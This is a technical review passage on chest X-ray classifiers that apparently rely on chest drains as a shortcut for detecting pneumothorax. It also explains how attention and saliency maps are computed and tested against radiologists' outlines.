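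If a model ranks the wrongly labelled films at chance, 0.5, and the real cases at some AUC *a*, the measured AUC is 0.6*a* + 0.4 × 0.5. A measured AUC of 0.77 then gives *a* = 0.95, which is as good as the result with drains, so wrong labels could account for the whole gap in that study. This calculation probably overstates the effect of wrong labels, since a film that somebody labelled positive may look more suspicious than the average healthy one, and the 0.60 may be based on few films. Still, the possibility of such errors makes the Munich and SIIM-ACR results more persuasive than the original ones, because people checked the images themselves for a pneumothorax in both collections.

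Patients with drains tend to be sicker and to have more lines and wires. A subgroup comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the drain, so some researchers edit the drain in or out of a single film.

Films of patients without a pneumothorax offer a partial answer, because the size of the air pocket plays no role there. Olesen and colleagues found that their classifiers gave higher pneumothorax scores to films with drains, and on CheXpert this held for disease-free films too. Some of those patients may have had a little air that the report left out, but a more visible pneumothorax seems unlikely to explain the higher scores.

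### Finding weak groups automatically

Olesen and colleagues tested slice discovery, a family of methods that look for groups of films on which a model does badly, without anyone specifying what those films have in common. It is a more developed form of the clustering in the 2019 audit. Their version takes the numbers from the classifier's second-to-last layer, compresses them to 128 per film, and clusters the diseased and disease-free films separately. It then ranks the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct answer. A person still has to look at the best and worst clusters and work out what distinguishes them.

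The results suggested that models relied on drains in both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, which helped explain why classifiers had repeatedly shown different accuracy for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. In CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women, so a model that relies on drains should raise more false alarms on men. The gap between the sexes was statistically significant on the original mix of films, but not after Olesen and colleagues equalized the share of drains.

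They then applied the method to atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, and suspected that the classifier was using the wires of heart monitors. To check, they labelled 100 films from each of the best and worst clusters. Among films with atelectasis, wires appeared on 99% in the best cluster and 50% in the worst. Among films without it, they appeared on 10% in the best cluster and 95% in the worst. This pattern would be expected if wires raise the score, but the labellers were not medical experts and nobody removed the wires to see whether the score changed. Few other results in this literature concern a finding other than pneumothorax.

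### Models trained on images and reports

The models described so far learned from lists of labels or, in several of Li and colleagues' encoders, partly from text. Another common approach, CLIP, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a film and its report produce similar numbers. The model can then classify a film without further training by comparing it with short phrases such as "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings".

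Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six medical CLIP models in this way on ChestX-ray14. They used an adjusted precision-recall score, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five of the six scored higher when the diseased films had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR (AUC 0.45), so it had little accuracy to lose on films without drains. Training on full reports, which often mention the drain, did not remove the gap in the models that could detect pneumothorax.

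Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of those five more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They froze MedCLIP's image encoder, attached a small classifier to each of its 16 blocks and one to the final output, and trained them all to detect pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14. The classifier on the final output had an AUC of 0.840 on films with drains, 0.812 on films without and 0.839 overall.

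The small gap between the two AUCs doesn't show that the model's scores are unaffected by drains, because Pedersen and colleagues split the disease-free films by drain status as well. The first AUC compares drained films only with each other, and the second compares only undrained films. If the model added a fixed amount to the score of every film with a drain, neither AUC would change. The added amount would affect only mixed pairs, where just one film has a drain, and the published results don't give those separately. The overall AUC and the number of films in each group imply that the AUC for mixed pairs averages about 0.85. That would fit a model unaffected by drains, but it would also fit an AUC of 0.92 when only the diseased film has a drain and 0.70 when only the healthy one does.

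The results from inside the network can also be interpreted in more than one way. Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose, most strongly for diseased films. Among healthy films, it was higher for those with drains. Other researchers had earlier found that artificial cues confined to one spot, such as a red square, also emerged in late layers. A drain is confined to one part of the film, but so is a pneumothorax, and confidence rose late on undrained cases too. The measure also doesn't distinguish confidence that the disease is present from confidence that it is absent.

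The drain labels are another weakness. NEATX covers only ChestX-ray14 films with a pneumothorax label, so Sourget and colleagues trained a detector on it to label the rest, and Pedersen and colleagues reused those labels. Of five unusual images that Pedersen and colleagues examined, three were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible. The five were not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate. Overall, though, the detector seems to find too many drains. It labelled 10,494 of the 22,931 disease-free test films (46%) as having one, compared with 13% in Munich and 11% in Li and colleagues' SIIM-ACR sample. Unless the patients were very different, many of those "drains" are probably other tubes or nothing.

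High accuracy on NEATX doesn't rule this out. The drain detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* found every drain in its NEATX test films, but its developers had set a very low threshold to miss as few drains as possible, and all those films came from patients with a pneumothorax label. Cheplygina and colleagues recommend their labels for training and warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

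### A commercial model without the gap

The main counter-example is Annalise CXR, a commercial classifier from Australia that scores 124 findings, including chest drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues tested it on 2,557 studies from an Australian radiology company and MIMIC-CXR in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). Three chest radiologists set the correct answers, with access to each patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports. For simple (non-tension) pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 on studies without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, the figures were 0.997 and 0.998.

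The study had 65 simple pneumothoraces without a drain, enough to rule out a drop close to the one in the 2019 audit. Its pneumothorax labels were also much better than ones taken from reports. But when Seah and colleagues removed the studies with drains, they also removed about 180 that had a drain but no pneumothorax. The result shows that the model can tell an undrained pneumothorax from a chest with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, which is the most important comparison for finding untreated patients. It does not show how the model ranks an untreated pneumothorax against a healed lung with a drain. Those pairs make up only about 3% of the total, so their AUC could be close to 0.5 without contradicting the published figures if the model ranked the drained pneumothoraces almost perfectly.

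Annalise.ai, which makes the software, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or seconded to it. One of those nine was also one of the three radiologists who set the correct answers. Oakden-Rayner, who had led the 2019 audit, was one of the other two authors. The test films came from different patients than the training films but from the same population, and Seah and colleagues say the result needs confirmation elsewhere.

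Seah and colleagues credit the separate labels for the model's resilience. As circumstantial evidence, they note that accuracy fell most for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups whose defining feature was not among the 124 training labels. But the fall was small, to 0.968, and a pneumothorax is harder to see on such films. The model also had the advantage of carefully labelled training data for pneumothorax itself. Rueckel and colleagues later reduced the influence of drains in a different way, by training on hand-drawn outlines of the pleura. Isolating the effect of the drain label would require training the same network on the same films with and without that label, which Seah and colleagues did not do.

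## How attention and saliency maps are made and read

Comparing a classifier's accuracy on films with and without drains can suggest that it relies on the drains, but doesn't show what it relied on in any one film. Researchers often use heatmaps called saliency maps for that. A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to the model's output. An attention map is a saliency map drawn from weights that the model computes as it runs. Different methods of making these maps measure different things, so two maps of the same film can disagree even if neither contains an error.

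### The first captioning models

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built a model that wrote captions for everyday photographs and gave every word its own map. An image network divides the photograph into a 14-by-14 grid and describes each cell *i* with a list of numbers, *a*<sub>i</sub>. Before the model writes word *t*, a small network compares each cell with a summary of the words so far and gives it a score, *e*<sub>t,i</sub>. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

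*α*<sub>t,i</sub> = exp(*e*<sub>t,i</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*e*<sub>t,k</sub>)

The model then blends the cells in those proportions, *z*<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *α*<sub>t,i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>, and uses the blend to choose the word. This is called soft attention, because every cell contributes a little. To display the weights, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid by a factor of 16 and blurred it. The model has only 196 attention weights per word, so the smooth outlines in such pictures come from the blurring.

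The training also included a penalty that pushes the model to spread its total attention weight evenly over the picture by the end of the caption. A map averaged over all the words would therefore tend to look even, regardless of which parts of the picture the model relied on for any one word.

Jing, Xie and Xing (2017), in *On the Automatic Generation of Medical Imaging Reports*, applied the idea to chest X-rays. Their model computes one image map per sentence and a second set of weights over ten keywords it predicts from the image. Attention improved the text only modestly. On a public collection from Indiana University, the full model scored 0.247 on BLEU-4, which measures how many four-word runs match the human report, compared with 0.224 for a version without attention. Much of a typical report can evidently be written without selecting a region. In one published example, the image weights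 for the sentence about the heart lie near the heart. In another, Jing and colleagues trace a wrong sentence to the keyword weights, so the image map could not have revealed the error.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *TieNet*, used attention to classify diseases as well as to write reports. TieNet makes a map *a*<sub>t</sub> for each word on a 16-by-16 grid, gives each word an importance *g*<sub>t</sub>, and adds the maps together:

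*a*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> *g*<sub>t</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *y*)

If the word "tube" has high importance, the drain is bright on the combined map. But the classifier uses that one map for all its labels, so a reader can't attribute a bright drain to the pneumothorax label in particular.

### Attention in current vision-language models

Current models have many layers, and each layer has several attention heads that compute separate sets of weights. A head derives a query vector *q* and a key vector *k* from each token. The weight that text token *t* gives to image token *j* is

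*A*<sub>t,j</sub> = exp(*q*<sub>t</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d*) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(*q*<sub>t</sub> · *k*<sub>m</sub> / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens that *t* can draw on, including text. To get a single map, researchers usually average over *H* heads and *L* layers:

*M*(*j*) = (1 / *LH*) Σ<sub>layers</sub> Σ<sub>heads</sub> *A*<sub>t,j</sub>

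*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) did this for MedGemma, using layers 10 to 20 and the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer. The result is a 16-by-16 map.

Averaging attention across heads can hide large differences between them. If one head out of eight puts 80% of its weight on a drain and the other seven put 2% each, the average is about 12%, the same as if every head had put 12% there. Text tokens also receive some of the weight. If only a tenth of it goes to the image and the plotting software stretches that tenth over the full colour range, a bright red patch may hold very little weight.

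The coarse grid is also a problem for small findings. To save memory, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran another model, Qwen3-VL, on an 8-by-8 grid, where a median-sized pneumothorax from the SIIM-ACR dataset would fill only about half a cell.

### Attention rollout

By the later layers, the token for one part of the film also contains information from other parts, so a weight on that token doesn't point cleanly to one place. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the information back to the input. They average the heads in each layer into a matrix *W* and mix it with the identity matrix *I*, because each layer adds its result to what was already there:

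*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout. If half of the output token's information comes from token B, and 40% of B's came from token C one layer earlier, then C contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% along that path. The multiplication adds up the contributions from all such paths.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment model, they compared both methods with gradients. Rollout's advantage was much smaller there, with a correlation of 0.13 against 0.09 for raw attention.

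Rollout has drawbacks for studying drains. Abnar and Zuidema designed it for models in which every token can draw on every other. In most report generators, a token can draw only on earlier ones, which biases rollout towards the start of the input unless researchers correct for it. *AtMan* (2023), which presents another explanation method, adapted rollout to such a model and found large artefacts at the last two image patches.

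The other, more basic drawback is that rollout produces the same map for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates what reaches the classifier, regardless of which class scores highest. If a classifier has labels for both support devices and pneumothorax, a bright drain on the map may only mean that the model is correctly detecting the drain for the device label.

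### Maps from gradients

Grad-CAM avoids that problem because it starts from the score for a chosen class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, the type behind CheXNet. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, *A*<sup>k</sup>, each showing roughly where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM first measures how much the score for class *c*, written *y*<sup>c</sup>, would rise if pattern *k* became stronger, averaged over the *Z* cells of the grid:

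*α*<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ∂*y*<sup>c</sup> / ∂*A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

It then adds the feature maps in those proportions and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

*L*<sup>c</sup> = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> *α*<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> *A*<sup>k</sup>)

The map is bright where the image has patterns that raise the class score. The standard map doesn't show evidence against the class, so for a missed pneumothorax it can't show what kept the score low. The method also works with the score for a word in a caption or an answer to a question, so it can be used on some report generators.

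Grad-CAM maps are coarse. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, CheXNet's final convolutional layer produces a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers about 2% of the image. If a drain and a pleural line lie in the same cell, the map can't separate them.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes another weakness of gradients. Its example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input produced the whole output. In the same way, if a drain is so obvious that the pneumothorax score has levelled off, a map based on plain gradients could fail to highlight it.

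Their solution, integrated gradients, gradually turns a baseline image *x*′ into the real film *x* and adds up the gradients along the way. Pixel *i* receives

(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*<sub>i</sub> d*α*,

where *F* is the model's score and *α* runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the film). In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 runs of the model. The values for all pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). If the score is 0.90 for the film and 0.05 for the baseline, they total 0.85.

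The usual baseline is a black image, and the first factor in the formula is zero for any pixel as black as the baseline. Air is close to black on a chest film, so a region of air can receive little or no credit even if the model relied on its darkness. Lighter areas, such as the edge of the lung or a white drain, can still receive some.

### Maps from covering parts of the image

A more direct method is to hide part of the image and run the model again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across a picture and recording the classifier's output at each position. The value for a region *r* is the fall in the score *s*:

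*D*(*r*) = *s*(whole film) − *s*(film with *r* covered)

Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each patch of a 16-by-16 grid in turn, which takes 256 extra model runs per film. This method can understate how much the model depends on a long object. If a drain crosses eight patches, covering one leaves seven visible, so the map may be faint along the whole drain.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many random parts at once. For each of *N* random masks, *M*<sub>i</sub> is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where the mask hides it. The importance of a pixel *λ* is approximately

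*S*(*λ*) ≈ (1 / (*N* × E[*M*])) Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*(*x* ⊙ *M*<sub>i</sub>) *M*<sub>i</sub>(*λ*),

where *f* is the model's score, ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, and E[*M*] is the average share of the image left visible. In words, a pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that left it visible. (In practice the masks have soft edges.) RISE needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial software that keeps its internals closed. The score can be the probability of the next word in a half-written sentence.

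Covering part of a film also adds visual features to it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval area revealed on a blank background may lead a classifier to detect a balloon. RISE turns hidden areas black, the colour of air on a chest film, so a mask could itself resemble a pneumothorax. A grey patch could resemble fluid or a mass.

### Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline

To score a map, researchers compare it with a region that a radiologist has marked. The simplest score is the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). A map counts as a hit if its brightest point falls inside the marked region, regardless of where the rest of the map lies, and the score is hits / (hits + misses).

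A second score, which *PSF-Med* calls coverage, is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the outline. On 200 PadChest films, coverage averaged 14.2% when a model kept its answer after the question was reworded and 8.4% when it changed its answer. Judging either figure requires knowing the size of the boxes, because a completely even map would score the share of the film that the box covers.

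Measuring overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), requires a cut-off. Researchers keep, say, the brightest 10% of the map's pixels, then divide the area these share with the outline by the total area the two cover. In *That's the Wrong Lung!* (2022), McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues tested GLoRIA, a model that matches report sentences to regions of a film. Its average IoU was 3.8%, 6.7% and 20.1% with cut-offs at 5%, 10% and 30% of the pixels. The scores are low partly because the outlines were boxes around whole anatomical regions. If a box covers a quarter of the film and researchers keep 5% of the pixels, even a perfectly placed map can't score above 20%.

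Some scores make a map look better than it is. *Is our attention misplaced?* (Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, 2026) reports 95% agreement between rollout maps and radiologists' boxes on chest films, and 88% for occlusion maps. The score counts every pixel on which map and box agree, including pixels outside both. The paper averages it over the whole test set, and the reported accuracies imply that about two-thirds of the set's chest films showed no disease. A blank map would score perfectly on every film without a box, and almost perfectly on any film with a small one.

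Even with a well-designed score, it is hard to tell a bad map from a bad model. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes cars by the road. An accurate map would highlight the road and lose points for missing the car. Likewise, an accurate map of a model that relies on drains should score badly against outlines of pneumothorax. A good score is also ambiguous, because the tip of a drain often lies over the trapped air, inside the outline. Researchers would need to outline the drain and the air separately and be cautious about areas where they overlap.

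### One film on a 4-by-4 grid

Suppose a film shows a small pneumothorax and a drain, and a model answers "yes" to a question about pneumothorax with a score of 0.90. The table gives invented percentages for how much of the image attention falls in each cell as the model produces that answer.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 4 | 15 (drain) | 3 (pneumothorax) |
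| Row 2 | 3 | 4 | 15 (drain) | 3 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 4 | 15 (drain) | 15 (drain) |
| Row 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The drain cells hold 60% of the attention, while the pneumothorax cell holds 3%, no more than a background cell. The map scores a miss in the pointing game when checked against an outline of the pneumothorax, and 3% of its attention is inside the outline, compared with 6.25% for an even map. If the cut-off keeps the four brightest cells, none of them overlap the outline. Yet the pixel-by-pixel agreement that Zhu and colleagues used would be 69%, because 11 of the 16 cells are outside both the outline and the four brightest cells.

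Covering part of the image tests whether the score depends on that part, which attention alone can't establish. Covering the four drain cells lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.35, so the score depends heavily on something in those cells, probably the drain, although the cells also contain lung. If the score had stayed at 0.90, the drain would have had little influence on it, even though the attention map would have been the same.

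Covering the pneumothorax cell lowers the score only to 0.88, so the score hardly depends on the pneumothorax while the drain is visible. The model may still be able to detect a pneumothorax. A given change in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), also moves the score *p* less when it is near 1. Covering the drain lowers the log-odds by 2.82 and covering the pneumothorax lowers them by 0.20, a ratio of about 14 to 1, whereas the raw drops of 0.55 and 0.02 give about 27 to 1.

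Covering both regions at once would help show whether the model uses the pneumothorax. If the score then fell from 0.35 to 0.34, the model would be making almost no use of it. If the score fell to 0.05, the model could evidently detect the air, but the air added little to the score while the drain was visible.

### Tying the map to a word

The example assumes that the map was made for the model's answer about pneumothorax. If it had been made for the word "tube", it would be reasonable for 60% of the attention to fall on the drain and only 3% on the pneumothorax. Attention on the tube is suspicious only when the model is writing "pneumothorax" or scoring that class. Even then it doesn't prove that the model is using a shortcut, since a radiologist who suspects a pneumothorax also checks the drain. A heatmap published without the word or class it was made for is therefore weak evidence of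 a shortcut.

A language model produces each word from the position before it, so the map for "pneumothorax" comes from the preceding token. In the sentence "There is no pneumothorax", producing "no" already makes the finding negative. The last word only determines which disease is absent, so a map for that word may reveal little about why the model ruled the disease out.

When a model doesn't mention a finding, its output contains no word for that finding and so no attention map for it. If the model omits a pneumothorax, for example, researchers can ask about it directly and map the answer. They can also supply the start of a sentence and apply RISE or a gradient method to the probability that "pneumothorax" comes next. Both approaches study a different task from the one in which the model omitted the finding.

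Comparing maps for several words on the same film also helps. If the drain is equally bright for "pneumothorax", "heart" and "ribs", it attracts attention regardless of the word. McInerney and colleagues show an example from GLoRIA in which the map barely moved when they changed "right" to "left" in the sentence. A single map from that model could have looked convincing even though the text had almost no effect on it.

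### Published examples

The figures in these papers offer little direct evidence about devices. Jing and colleagues illustrate attention with three films, none of which concerns a device. Sadanandan and Behzadan show maps for three films with marked disease. MedGemma's maps are broad or nearly empty, Qwen3-VL's is almost uniform, and only Grad-CAM on a chest X-ray classifier reliably peaks near the radiologist's outline. Neither paper gives a rule for choosing its examples. Although lettering is not a medical device, the COVID-19 maps that highlighted lettering in the corner are a closer parallel.

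TieNet's examples do involve tubes, but they highlight words in the generated report, not regions of the film. The paper shows 24 films, each with the radiologist's report beside the model's. Four of the radiologists' reports describe a pneumothorax. The generated reports for those four films all mention a tube or catheter, but only one reports a pneumothorax. For one film, the radiologist noted a left chest tube and a "very small left apical pneumothorax", while the generated report mentioned "bilateral chest tubes" and left out the pneumothorax. For another, the generated report described a chest tube and "no definite evidence of pneumothorax".

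We would expect this pattern from a model that notices tubes and misses subtle disease, but four films from a 2018 model are weak evidence. Wang and colleagues don't say how they picked the 24. The model also got the number of tubes wrong in the first case, so it may have been writing a familiar phrase instead of describing the film.

The choice of examples matters as much for maps as for reports. If one film in 50 produced a map centred on the drain by chance, a researcher who looked through 200 films would find about four striking examples. A more convincing figure would show films picked at random or by a rule fixed in advance, include maps for both "tube" and "pneumothorax", and state how often the pattern appeared.

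## Tests of whether the maps can be trusted

Since 2018, researchers have tested saliency maps in several ways, and most saliency methods have failed at least one test. These failures matter especially for drains, because a bright object with sharp edges can stand out on a map for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

### Maps from networks with random weights

If a map shows what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

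Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomizing the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training, and its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps.

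A drain has two long, sharp edges, so a method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight it even in a network that had never been trained on chest X-rays.

A weakness of the randomization test is that its result depends on the images and the task, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). Guided backpropagation passed when the test pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method that fails on photographs of birds may therefore pass on radiographs, or vice versa.

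### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

A hospital would want to know whether a map can alert someone to a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately planted shortcuts in networks. In one experiment, they added an "MGH" hospital tag to every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class and trained networks to sort the X-rays by bone age. They counted a network as reliant on the tag if adding the tag to other images moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

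When the tag was in the image, the maps of reliant networks highlighted it, and the maps of normal networks often did too. The table shows how similar the maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Images | Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
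| Knee X-rays | Plain gradients | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog photographs | Plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog photographs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog photographs, the plain-gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that did not use the tag than for the one that did. Someone looking at a single map could not have told which network it came from.

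The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a saliency map. Warning participants about possible false cues did not lower the median with a saliency map. The median fell to 2 only when participants were warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user names in advance.

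Drains are a relatively favourable case because they are visible and researchers already suspect them. For such cues, Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing images that contain the cue and making the map for the class it predicts, which here means a pneumothorax map on films with a drain. They found the mapping methods ineffective for unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that this is true in general, argues that some methods may work, and proposes a score for comparing methods.

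### Benchmarks on chest films

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained pneumothorax classifiers on the SIIM-ACR dataset and compared eight types of map with hand-drawn outlines of the air. They treated each map pixel's brightness as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the outline, and scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The best method, XRAI, scored 0.224. Grad-CAM did no better than a fixed picture made by averaging the outlines from other films, which scored 0.142. A U-Net, a network trained to draw outlines, scored 0.404.

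XRAI located the air best but failed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation passed the test, which it had failed in 2018, but Arun and colleagues had set their own criterion for passing. After randomization, a map had to differ from the original as much as maps of two different films differ from each other.

They also trained the same type of network twice from different random starts. Depending on the method, the similarity between the two networks' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, compared with 0.98 for the outlines from two U-Nets. The maps could be noisy, or the two networks could have learned different cues, for example if one relied on drains more than the other. Arun and colleagues scored the maps only against the air, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that classifiers trained on this collection respond to tubes. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to what the classifiers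 learned rather than to errors in the maps.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods of mapping ten findings, including support devices. Two radiologists outlined the findings on CheXpert test films, and three others marked the same films to set a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods.

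The classifier detected devices with an AUC of 0.969. But on films where it had correctly detected one, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map for the device label fell on a device only 35.7% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists' points. Saporta and colleagues don't say whether the maps or the model caused the low scores, but they call rejecting a sound model because of a bad map "our nightmare scenario". For devices, the map seems more likely to be at fault, because it is hard to see how a classifier could reach 0.969 without using the devices.

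The same study found that Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregular findings, and that when a film had several instances of a finding, it often highlighted one large area covering them all. This helps explain the misses, because a drain is long and thin, and a patient who has one often has other lines as well. The maps also had only 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarged to the size of the film.

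A later study, *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), tested general-purpose multimodal models on the same films but left out the device outlines to focus on disease.

These hit rates also depend on the size of the target. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reports that the reference outlines in this collection, CheXlocalize, have a median area of 19.4% of the image, so even a random point would hit many of them. To correct for this, the paper compares each box with boxes of the same size placed elsewhere on the film.

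In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) asked whether a map could warn of a wrong result. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on ChestX-ray14, then tested them on films from that collection, from Stanford and from Hanoi. On the CheXlocalize findings, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. On the ChestX-ray14 films with boxes, the brightest point of the transformer's map never fell on a pneumothorax. Grad-CAM nevertheless passed the randomization test for both networks, so passing it is weak evidence that a map points to the right place.

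To test the maps as a warning signal, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each one was concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital, this measure separated the convolutional network's correct positive results from its false alarms with an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than chance. A simple confidence measure, the distance between the network's score and its threshold, had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the map to a detector based on confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, adding it made the detector worse for the convolutional network, because concentrated maps were associated with correct results there, whereas at the training hospital they had been weakly associated with errors.

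That is strong evidence against using heatmaps as a general way to detect errors. It is less informative about drains, because a drain lies inside the chest, so Chapagai and colleagues' measure would treat a map centred on the drain as well placed.

### Maps that ignore the sentence

The GLoRIA map that barely moved when "right" became "left" was typical of that model. McInerney and colleagues made the same swap on a larger set of films, or replaced the sentence with a random one from another report, and checked how well the new map matched the region the original sentence described. The scores hardly changed with either edit, and fell only when the researchers replaced the reference boxes with boxes from other films.

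GLoRIA's maps therefore depended on the X-ray but very little on the sentence. A radiologist rated the maps 1.8 out of 5 for precision and 1.7 for how intuitive they were. The problem may be partly fixable, since training a new version of the model on boxes for just 30 examples raised pixel-level AUC from 0.56 to 0.64.

### *Attention Without Grounding*

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the most detailed tests of attention maps in current VLMs. They examined MedGemma, two fine-tuned versions of it, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL. They used two chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM as controls, because a test that every model failed might itself be faulty.

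The first test used 637 PadChest films on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. Sadanandan and Behzadan kept the brightest tenth of each attention map and measured how well it covered the box. MedGemma's average coverage was 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for a box shifted to one side, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for one placed far away. The same pattern appeared in both fine-tuned versions and in every group of layers they tried. The confidence interval for the true box, 0.031 to 0.044, includes the average for the shifted box. The safest reading is that the attention maps covered the disease no better than they covered misplaced boxes, not that the model's attention avoids disease.

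In the second test, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared several types of heatmap with radiologists' outlines in 643 CheXlocalize samples. No method put more than 22% of a VLM's map inside the outline, while both classifiers clearly beat shuffled maps on every measure. They conclude that the VLMs' poor results come from their heatmaps, not from the test.

The individual figures support a weaker conclusion. One of the two classifiers put 20.9% of its map inside the outline, slightly less than the 21.4% for attention in the best version of MedGemma. The brightest point on its map fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, compared with 42.9% for MedGemma after the more extensive fine-tuning. The contrast is much clearer for MedGemma without fine-tuning, at 7.2%, and for Qwen3-VL, whose brightest point never fell inside the outline. Only eight of the samples showed a pneumothorax, so the test provides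 almost no evidence about that finding.

The third test compared attention with the effect of covering each part of the film. Sadanandan and Behzadan greyed out one patch at a time, recorded how much the model's answer changed, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights. An accurate map should give a clearly positive correlation. The table also shows how much of the attention, and how much of the effect of covering patches, fell inside the radiologists' boxes.

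| Model | Correlation | Attention inside the box | Covering effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, limited fine-tuning | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, full fine-tuning | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

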